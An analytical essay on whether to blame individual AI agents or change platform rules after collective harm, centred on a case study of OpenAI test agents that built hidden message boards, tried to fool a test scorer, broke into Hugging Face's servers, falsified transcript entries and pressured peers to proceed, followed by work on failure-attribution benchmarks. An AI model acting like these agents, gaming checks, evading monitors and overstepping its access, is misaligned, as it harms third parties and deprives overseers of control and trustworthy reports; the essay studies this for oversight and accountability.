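# When Many AI Agents Cause Harm Together: Finding the Culprits or Changing the Rules

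## The two responses and what separates them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, trading or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Many agents now act at once on the same platform, a shared environment whose operator can set rules for every agent in it, such as a stock exchange, an email network or a company's internal servers. Sometimes the combined actions of many agents cause a collective harm, whether or not any one of them broke a rule. The people in charge can respond in two broad ways. Culprit-finding means identifying the agents, models or people responsible and correcting, removing or punishing them. A system-level rule change alters the rules, prices, incentives or technical design for everyone on the platform, regardless of who was at fault.

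Suppose a block of flats shares one internet line, which becomes very slow every evening. The landlord can look for a culprit, using the router's records to find the tenant who downloads hundreds of films and cutting him off. Or she can change the rules by capping every tenant's speed between seven and eleven. Cutting off one tenant doesn't affect his neighbours' service, and it works if he really does use most of the line. The cap works even if nobody is to blame, but it also slows the tenant who needs full speed for a single video call.

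### Where to look for a culprit, and what to change instead

Each human wrongdoer has one body, so it is obvious what counts as a single culprit, but with AI agents there are several possibilities. The smallest unit is usually an instance, which is one running copy of an agent. The next is the model, the trained system from which thousands of copies may run at the same time. The culprit could also be the operator, meaning the person or company that set the agent to work, or the developer that trained the model. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two legal scholars and a philosopher, make finer divisions, including single conversation threads and the subagents that an agent starts to do part of its job. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists several candidates for one agent's failure, including the agent itself, the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's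 command line, and the company whose training left the model open to manipulation.

How far a correction reaches depends on whether it targets an instance, a model or an operator. Shutting down an instance stops that copy and leaves the rest running. Retraining the model changes every copy, including those that did no harm. If all the agents on a platform are copies of one model, retraining it comes close to a system-level change. After agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to one unreleased research model, which is a model-level finding. A fine or a closed account targets the operator.

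All of this depends on attribution, or establishing which agent caused an outcome and which person or company was behind it. Several proposals would attach an identifier to each agent for this purpose. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) adds a link from each new instance to the instance that created it, so an investigator who catches one of a thousand copies can trace it back to the original.

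System-level changes take at least five forms. An operator can ban an action for everyone. It can set a rate limit, which caps how often one account or agent may act in a given period. It can charge for an action, and a corrective charge is set to match the action's externality, the cost it imposes on others that the actor does not pay. A city's congestion charge for cars is a familiar example. The operator can also use a circuit breaker, which automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Finally, it can redesign the platform so that the harmful act becomes impossible or pointless.

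Most real measures combine the two responses. A new speed limit applies to every driver, but somebody still has to catch the speeders. Software can enforce a limit of 100 messages a day by refusing the 101st, but an operator with fifty accounts can send 5,000 unless someone can tell that the accounts belong together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make market rules the first layer of their scheme for governing groups of agents. They then add safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation, because they think no single measure is likely to suffice.

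### Three kinds of collective harm

Which response can work depends largely on how much of the harm each agent causes. When a few agents do most of the damage, like the tenant with the films, finding them is worth a lot of effort, and a rule for everyone mostly burdens agents that did little.

In other cases, every agent contributes a little to the harm and none breaks a rule. If 10,000 agents each check a small website once a minute, the site may go down even though each agent behaved reasonably. Investigators can have perfect records of such an event and still find nobody to correct. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some outcomes have "no single point of failure to locate" because the behaviour appears only when agents interact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that agents can behave badly as a group even when each acts as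 its developers intended. The studies it cites only weakly support this claim, because they use different notions of good behaviour and none establishes that the individual agents were faultless before they interacted.

In other cases, the agents coordinate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did so over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent's part in such a scheme may be trivial, such as posting a password where the others can read it. Removing that agent leaves the password on the board. The people in charge can act against the members or close the channel. Closing the channel changes the platform and affects every agent that used it for something harmless.

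### Many hands

Harm with many contributors was a problem for theories of blame long before AI agents existed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

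When contributions are small and interchangeable, asking which agents caused the harm can implicate all of them. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, recommend a legal test under which something counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a server fails at 1,000 requests a second and 1,500 agents send one each in the same second. Removing any one request would not have prevented the failure. Yet each request belongs to some set of exactly 1,000 that would have been enough to crash the server, and that set would have fallen short without it. The test therefore counts all 1,500 requests as causes. Porter and colleagues add that being a cause does not make anyone liable or blameworthy, and they warn against blaming the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system.

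Decades later, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) conceded that the individual shares of blame for an oil spill or a financial crisis may not add up to anything like the size of the disaster, but he still thought investigators should pursue them. His cautionary example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. Its report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which offices needed redesigning. Thompson's remedy was to separate personal errors from structural defects and then appoint named overseers to answer for the structure from that day on. Even a pure rule change may therefore need much of the same investigation as finding culprits, though its purpose would be to learn what to rebuild.

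Finding the culprits is harder in one respect when they are AI agents. In a human organisation, a chain of command settles who bears the final responsibility, but *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that systems of many agents lack this. The agent that hands out the tasks has nominal authority but sees little of how its subagents reason, while each subagent controls its own step but lacks the wider context.

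### Errors of persons and errors of systems

Safety research has its own version of the dispute. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two approaches to mistakes in medicine. The person approach attributes the unsafe acts of nurses, surgeons and pharmacists to carelessness or poor motivation, and responds with retraining, discipline, lawsuits and shaming. The system approach is based on the expectation that people will err, and focuses on working conditions such as understaffing, time pressure and alarms that staff don't trust. Reason compared individual errors to mosquitoes, which keep coming when swatted one at a time, and argued that it is better to drain the swamp.

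He had some evidence from aviation maintenance, which he thought similar to medicine in many respects. Reviewers there judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. He also observed that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so replacing the person does little to prevent them. And an organisation learns about its weak points only if staff report their near misses, which they won't do unless they trust that an honest report will go unpunished. A similar problem arises with AI agents, though it is the humans behind them who fear the consequences. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone who risks liability for an agent's acts has a reason to prefer that the acts be hard to trace.

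The reply came from inside medicine. In *Personal accountability in healthcare* (2012), the physician Robert Wachter described a neurologist who twice refused to accept the transfer of a patient with a worsening head injury. Later, when the patient was deteriorating in the neurologist's own hospital, the neurologist took a call at home and put off the examination until morning, by which time the patient had died. Wachter allowed that better systems might have helped, but the refusal to come in looked to him like a personal failing. He had made the complaint more bluntly in The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009). Staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands between 30% and 70% of the times they should have, and whenever he asked what anyone was doing about it, he heard that they were trying to fix the system.

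This complaint does not apply to Reason's own view. Wachter quotes him as calling a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", since a small share of unsafe acts is egregious and deserves severe sanctions. Wachter and his co-author Peter Pronovost added that a hospital should meet certain conditions first. Before it punishes anyone for unwashed hands, there should be strong evidence that washing prevents harm, staff should know the rule, the hospital should have made it easy to follow, and a fair audit should be in place. After that, a clinician who keeps ignoring the rule can no longer blame the system. The same order seems sensible for a platform full of agents, since operators can hardly be held responsible for breaking a rule that the platform never stated or made practical to follow.

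### When a penalty deters

Punishing culprits can work by removing a faulty agent or prompting its correction. If the punishment is also meant to deter others, it must satisfy pF > g, where g is the gain from a harmful act, F is the penalty and p is the probability that the penalty falls on whoever committed the act. If an act brings in 50 and the platform catches one offender in ten, F has to exceed 500. This assumes that the operator or the agent itself weighs the average penalty against the average gain. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same idea in its model of agents, subtracting a sanction from each agent's ordinary payoff, and treats the sanction as a corrective charge.

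The penalty also has to fall on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna takes the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter either of them. Copies of one model that pursue a shared goal could be like the twins in the second case, and banning one copy would then hardly affect the group.

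The penalty F also has a ceiling. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that human accountability relies on how hard it is for people to change their faces and relationships, whereas a sanctioned agent can potentially clone itself and get new credentials. If a new identity costs c, the offender loses at most c from a ban, and the condition for deterrence becomes p × min(F, c) > g. When c is less than g, a ban deters nobody, even if the platform catches every offender. Only a penalty that affects the operator's money or legal standing, not just the account, can exceed this ceiling.

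The alternative is to raise c. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies communities where anyone can return under a new name. It finds that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a reputation. Deposits that an agent forfeits for misconduct have a similar effect. Both measures fall on honest newcomers too, so finding culprits here relies on a rule that burdens everyone.

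### Two platforms with 1,000 agents

Two hypothetical platforms illustrate the choice. On platform A, 1,000 agents each gain 2 from an activity that causes 5 in harm to others. On platform B, ten agents each gain 50 and cause 400 in harm, while the other 990 each gain 2 and cause 1 in harm. The operator can either remove ten agents (on platform B, the ten most harmful) or charge every agent a flat 5. An agent stops the activity if the charge exceeds its gain. The balance is the agents' gains minus the harm to others. It excludes the charge, which only moves money between parties.

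| Platform and response | Agents still active | Total gain | Total harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no response | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | −3,000 |
| A, remove ten | 990 | 1,980 | 4,950 | −2,970 |
| A, charge of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, no response | 1,000 | 2,480 | 4,990 | −2,510 |
| B, remove the ten worst | 990 | 1,980 | 990 | +990 |
| B, charge of 5 | 10 | 500 | 4,000 | −3,500 |

On platform A, removing ten agents cuts the harm by 1%, while the charge ends all of it. On platform B, removing the right ten cuts the harm by about 80%. The flat charge there is worse than doing nothing, because the ten pay 5 out of their 50 and carry on, while the 990 agents that did more good than harm leave. Raising the charge above 50 would stop the ten as well, but it would leave the platform empty.

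A charge matched to each agent's own harm, 400 for the ten and 1 for the rest, would do as well on platform B as removal. But to set it, the operator has to know how much harm each agent does, which again requires attribution. Removal can work even with a crude filter. Each of the ten does a net harm of 350 and each useful agent a net good of 1, so removing all ten along with 100 useful agents still leaves a balance of +890.

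This result fails when agents can easily replace their identities. If a new account costs 1, the ten return immediately. If the operator catches them half the time, losing an account must cost more than 100 to deter a gain of 50, so suppose every agent must post a deposit of 101. The useful agents get their deposits back unless the operator takes them by mistake. If each has a 2% chance of losing its deposit this way, the average cost is 2.02, which is more than the 2 it stood to gain.

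## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had changed the rules of its test platform less than a week before. After the attack, it changed the rules again, much more drastically, and shut down the main model involved.

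Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by three people from outside the company, both published on 26 August. The investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

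### From the first note to the attack

OpenAI ran these agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers with restricted connections. Most of the agents had no permitted way to contact one another, and many had no internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared package repository, an internally hosted copy of a product called Artifactory.

On 12 May, during a training run, one agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the repository asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the repository served as a message board. None of this required a break-in, because OpenAI had issued all of them the same login.

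OpenAI staff noticed the agents' activity more than once. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for the public, acknowledges that a team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents in a security test that were using the repository as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights over the repository on 26 June. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the repository, and the outage finally led OpenAI to open a security incident.

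OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July. By the end of the next day it had built a replacement, withdrawn the shared login from new work, blocked the flawed functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Within hours of finding one another, agents on the new board had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task without breaking into anything. But a paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string they had got in the wrong way. They then put most of their joint effort into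 fooling this scorer, and according to METR they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had generated.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this on 20 July, after an alert about a separate attack on its own systems.

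### Why the first fix failed

The measures of 5 and 6 July were a system-level rule change, since they applied to every agent that used the repository. They worked in one sense, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed on 6 July, and the agents did not regain administrator rights until 13 July, when they found a different flaw.

But OpenAI had designed the measures to stop break-ins, and the agents could exchange messages without breaking in. The people leading the response did not know about the board or grasp its importance, and the rebuild erased it only as a "side effect", in OpenAI's words. The second board used folder names instead of files. Creating it required only permission to install packages, and as far as METR could tell, Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep users' activities separate. This is a case of displacement, in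 which harmful activity moves to another place, channel or method after someone closes the first.

The agents also faced the same kind of impossible task as before, so they had the same reasons to look for help. The agent that founded the main board on 8 July did not know that other agents had started one about five hours earlier. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, mentions two more boards in the same repository and at least two meeting places on the open internet. Reason's argument about people applies here too. Stopping the founder of the main board would have achieved little, because another board was already running.

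The model was probably part of the problem. OpenAI says the agents behind the second board ran on a model trained while the first board was in use. Wiping the repository deleted the notes but didn't change what the model had learned. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had already suspected on 8 August that the key to the incident was that it began during training, when a reward signal shapes what a model does. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without a board, so it's uncertain how much this training contributed.

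The failure is weak evidence against rule changes in general, because OpenAI rewrote the rules without knowing what most needed to change. If the staff who answered the alert on 27 June had read what the agents were posting and passed it on, the engineers could have dealt with the messages as well as the break-in.

### The evidence against particular agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the main board and about 700 joined the attack, so the great majority did neither. At first glance, this seems like a good case for finding the culprits.

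The investigators could also establish in detail which agent had done what. They matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent and found the exact action behind 93. This depended on OpenAI handing over the transcripts. The whole investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The investigators found that agents had falsified entries in around 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications.

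Knowing who sent a message doesn't settle how much it mattered. The agent that took over from the main board's founder on 9 July handed out hundreds of assignments, but it was not a main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face. The two agents had the same task, but the new one had a much larger computation budget left, and the founder sent it a file of notes. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, beginning near 20% and falling to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Most of that work concerned the scorer, and the agent seems to have dropped Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing useful there.

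Other agents had more to do with the break-in. One of them found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and, early the next morning, found the first way to extract data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon a different agent became the first to run commands on the servers, and it soon became a leading coordinator. Stopping the agent that found the credentials might have delayed the attack, but only if OpenAI had acted almost at once. The agent posted the credentials to the board immediately, and any agent there could then use them.

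Events on 12 July give some idea of what would have happened without the leaders. At about 01:30 UTC, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. The loss of the leaders may not explain the drop, because many ordinary participants disappeared at the same time, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue since the break-in had revealed little about the scorer.

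The attack also continued without them. Over the following day the remaining agents collected more credentials, got into Hugging Face's internal network and copied its source code. By 13 July another agent was coordinating much of the work. Hugging Face ended the attack by locking the agents out. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the repository. According to OpenAI, they used these to regain administrator rights.

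### What the agents had in common

The tasks are the clearest shared cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had set both the tasks and the limits on reasoning, and some of those limits were far above what its customers get.

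METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined it, though some perhaps only briefly. These agents were already using a forbidden channel, so the figure may not hold for agents in general. Within this group, joining was so common that it reveals little about any particular agent.

Few of the agents seem to have joined because a leader told them to. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, but the gap between the first figure and the other two is large.

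OpenAI's training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about level, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, which rewards cooperation with other agents.

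OpenAI also tested how much the setup mattered. Its public products come with instructions to stay within bounds and with software that governs how the model uses its tools. The July tests used lighter, generic instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the production setup "can" reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of 100 or more. That may not be the average reduction, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. Even a tenfold drop would mean that OpenAI could prevent most of the harm without retraining, by changing the setup for every agent at once.

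It is less clear whether an agent would follow such instructions when hundreds of other agents are pressing it to do otherwise. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead.

Although the agents worked under shared conditions, some read the board and declined to take part, and one of them called the break-in "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

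### One culprit or seven hundred

The number of culprits depends on what counts as a culprit. Mowshowitz's blog post *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes Hugging Face's description of the attacker as a single "autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". METR counted about 700 agents, all belonging to one company, OpenAI. Roughly 95% were copies of the unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

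There are good grounds for treating the copies of a model as one culprit. They share whatever dispositions training gave them, and penalties on single copies would have deterred very little here. A platform can at most fail a copy's task or end its run, and agents on the board accepted both for the benefit of the others. The group wanted to run experiments on the scorer and the test environment that were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Agents volunteered, sometimes under pressure, and several crashed or ended their own runs. This is close to the case of the twins who are content as long as one of them succeeds, although many of the volunteers already considered their own task lost and so had little to give up.

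Yet the copies did not act as one agent. They had different tasks, budgets and information, and they got in each other's way, sometimes ignoring requests to pause. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody had wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted keys so that others could check the signatures, in effect creating an attribution system. Copies of the same model can differ only in their situation, such as the task and the messages they have read, or by chance, so the model alone cannot fully explain why some copies refused and others joined.

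Blaming only the research model would also be a mistake. It made up 95% of the attackers, but that shows it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol only if it made up less than 95% of the agents OpenAI launched, and neither report gives that figure. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to the research model, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied private data, and a third model caused part of the trouble on 19 July. Retraining only the research model would not have changed the other two.

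That leaves OpenAI, which trained the models, set the tasks and ran the platform. Its legal position is uncertain. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for a remedy outside the courts. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he requested $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and the release of the attack's details for others to study. Hugging Face had borne the costs of a test it had no part in, which makes them an externality. Providing the computing resources would shift some of those costs back to OpenAI.

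### What OpenAI changed after the attack

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted on several levels in quick succession. The table sorts the main steps by what they targeted.

| Date (2026) | Step | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, then blocked the test entirely | Platform |
| 20 July | Shut down six computing processes and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Instance |
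| 20 July | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Platform |
| From 20 July | Cut off the sandboxes' outgoing network access; blocked Artifactory and later removed it | Platform |
| 23–29 July | Shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away its weights | Model |
| 25 July | Stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives | Model |
| By late August | Paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Model |
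| By late August | Began training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Model |
| By late August | Required monitoring of written reasoning in training and tests where models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools | Platform |
| In progress | Clearer rules on when staff must pass on a warning and who may stop a run | Staff |

Only the deletion of processes and accounts was aimed at particular agents, and that was mostly cleanup. OpenAI did not try to separate the 700 attackers from the agents that had refused. Locking away the model family removed both groups, and the network restrictions disrupted research projects unrelated to the attack. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and only some of the other work was slowly resuming.

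The monitoring rule combines both responses. It covers all the training and tests in its scope, but an alert directs staff to a specific run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause that run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. METR did not assess the remedies, and both reports appeared too early to show how agents adapt to them. The agents had got round the early July fix in about a day.

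### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, considers the worst failure to be that staff repeatedly saw the agents communicating but neither stopped them nor told the people in charge. He also objects that OpenAI patched the repository and immediately resumed running models that had learned to cheat together. By this argument, OpenAI needed to fix the models as well as the platform in July. He also notes a discrepancy in OpenAI's admission of fault. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in its technical report.

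OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Mowshowitz replies that these factors caused one another and that the combination won't stay unlikely. The record supports him on the first point. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way round them, persistent agents kept looking until they found the message board, and the messages there drew them into the attack. He also accuses OpenAI of mistaking treatment of the symptoms for a cure. The hundredfold drop under the production setup is open to this objection, because the model may be better controlled but no less inclined to misbehave. If so, the platform's rules would have to stop it every time.

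OpenAI says the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders", but it doesn't explain why the staff who knew about the board failed to tell them. It is still reviewing this. Thompson criticised a similar gap in the report on the attacks of 11 September. OpenAI's plan to decide who may stop a run is at least in line with Thompson's advice to make named people answerable for the structure.

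Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the prompt it gave the agents. METR describes part of the prompt, which clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents were therefore not simply following a badly worded order.

The outside investigation has its own limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, could redact non-public information and supplied the computing credits. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but denied that their work was truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR concedes that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.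 The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

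## Tracing fault among AI agents and the people behind them

Researchers have measured how well AI systems do the kind of investigative work that METR's investigators delegated to them, but only on small teams of agents that fail at an ordinary task, such as answering a question from the web. Even in these small teams, an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to identify. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), concludes that tracing faults by hand becomes impractical as runs get longer.

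### The decisive error

An investigator starts with the log, which lists every step of the run in order and the agent that took it. Most logs of failed runs contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a counterfactual test to find the ones that matter. A mistake is a "decisive error" if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted to the correction.

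Suppose an office needs 500 light bulbs and gives the job to three agents:

1. The reader looks at the supplier's page and reports that a box holds 10 bulbs. In fact it holds 100.
2. The calculator divides 500 by 10 and requests 50 boxes.
3. The buyer has instructions to check every order against the supplier's page. It skips the check and orders 50 boxes, so the office receives 5,000 bulbs.

The office would have received five boxes if either the reader had reported the right number or the buyer had done its check. Both errors are decisive, so the counterfactual test does not identify a single culprit, even with a complete log.

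Researchers avoid this problem by adopting a convention. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, which here is the reader's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent, so they would choose the buyer. A developer who owns all three agents can repair both the reader and the buyer. But if those two come from different companies, the convention could decide who pays for 4,500 unwanted bulbs.

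The test can also fail to identify anyone. In the earlier example of 1,500 requests that overload a server, no agent made a decisive error, but every request counts as a cause under the legal test that Porter and colleagues recommend.

### How often AI systems find the right agent

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Software had assembled most of these systems, but one, Magentic-One, was a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts divided the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. Labelling the 184 failures took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

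The researchers then asked AI models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same agents and steps. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with the right answer 53.5% of the time. Showing the log one entry at a time worked better for finding the step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have found the agent in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the kind of team, and the step in 4% to 19%. The models were therefore clearly better than chance at finding the agent, but barely better at finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

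The models did better at spotting patterns across many failures. For Magentic-One, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That may be enough for a developer deciding what to repair, but not for a court, which has to decide about one particular accident.

Chen and colleagues thought the logs were part of the problem. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had read, and they judged that this made at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the agents' inputs, settings and tool use, plus the software needed to rerun each system. The best method picked suspects from the log, then reran the system from the suspect step to see what changed. When the model was also given the correct answer to the team's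 task, this method found the right agent 66.7% of the time and the right step 33.3% of the time. Without the answer, the rates were 60.6% and 27.6%.

The scores aren't directly comparable with those from Who&When because the two benchmarks define the decisive error differently. Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of removing information from their own logs. Without the inputs and settings, one method's accuracy fell from 30% to 17% at finding the step where the decisive error occurred, and from 66% to 54% at finding the agent responsible. Better record-keeping could therefore help about as much as a better method of tracing fault.

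*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether failure attribution has a single right answer. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an agent writes code before any agent has searched the web. An analyst who expects the search to come first would consider this a mistake, but another may find it acceptable.

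Some of this disagreement probably arose because In and colleagues let the experts apply their own idea of a correct strategy. The experts who labelled TraceElephant had a definition to follow and fuller logs. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts can evidently reach consistent verdicts when they follow a clear rule, but they could agree on different verdicts under a different rule, as the light bulb example shows.

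MP-Bench scores a model on how well its ranking of suspect steps matches the experts' ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model, scored 0.44 on the hand-built team, against 0.13 for random guessing, and 0.79 on the automatically assembled teams, against 0.31. Combining three models from different families raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that earlier models looked incompetent mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their results show that a model can draw up a good list of suspects, but that is easier than choosing between them.

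All three benchmarks used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But a better model would not settle whether to blame the reader or the buyer, because that depends on what each agent's job was and who is responsible for it.

### From small teams to thousands of agents

The benchmark teams are unusually easy to investigate. Their agents take turns, so the log has a definite order, and their shared task has a known correct answer, so everyone agrees that the run failed. One developer also holds all the records.

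Thousands of agents with different owners would have none of these advantages. They would act at the same time and towards different goals, so the same action could be an error for one owner and a success for another. Each company would hold part of the record and might have reasons to withhold it. METR had to deal with falsified entries even in the July incident, where a single company owned all the agents and shared the transcripts. None of the three benchmarks includes agents that tamper with the log.

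The events would also be much harder to repeat. The best method on TraceElephant depends on rerunning the team with one step changed. An investigator can't restart a market or a public network with the same participants in the same state, so the counterfactual test would have to rely on a simulation or on judgement. The accuracy figures for small teams are therefore weak evidence of how often an investigator would find the right agent in a large group.

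### Identifiers, logs and cheap pseudonyms

Even after finding the right agent, an investigator has to establish who answers for it, which takes two kinds of record. An activity log might show that agent 4471 placed an order at 10:02, but not who was behind the agent. A register of identifiers would then show which company developed agent 4471 and which one was using it. Without the log, the register would only list everyone who might have been responsible.

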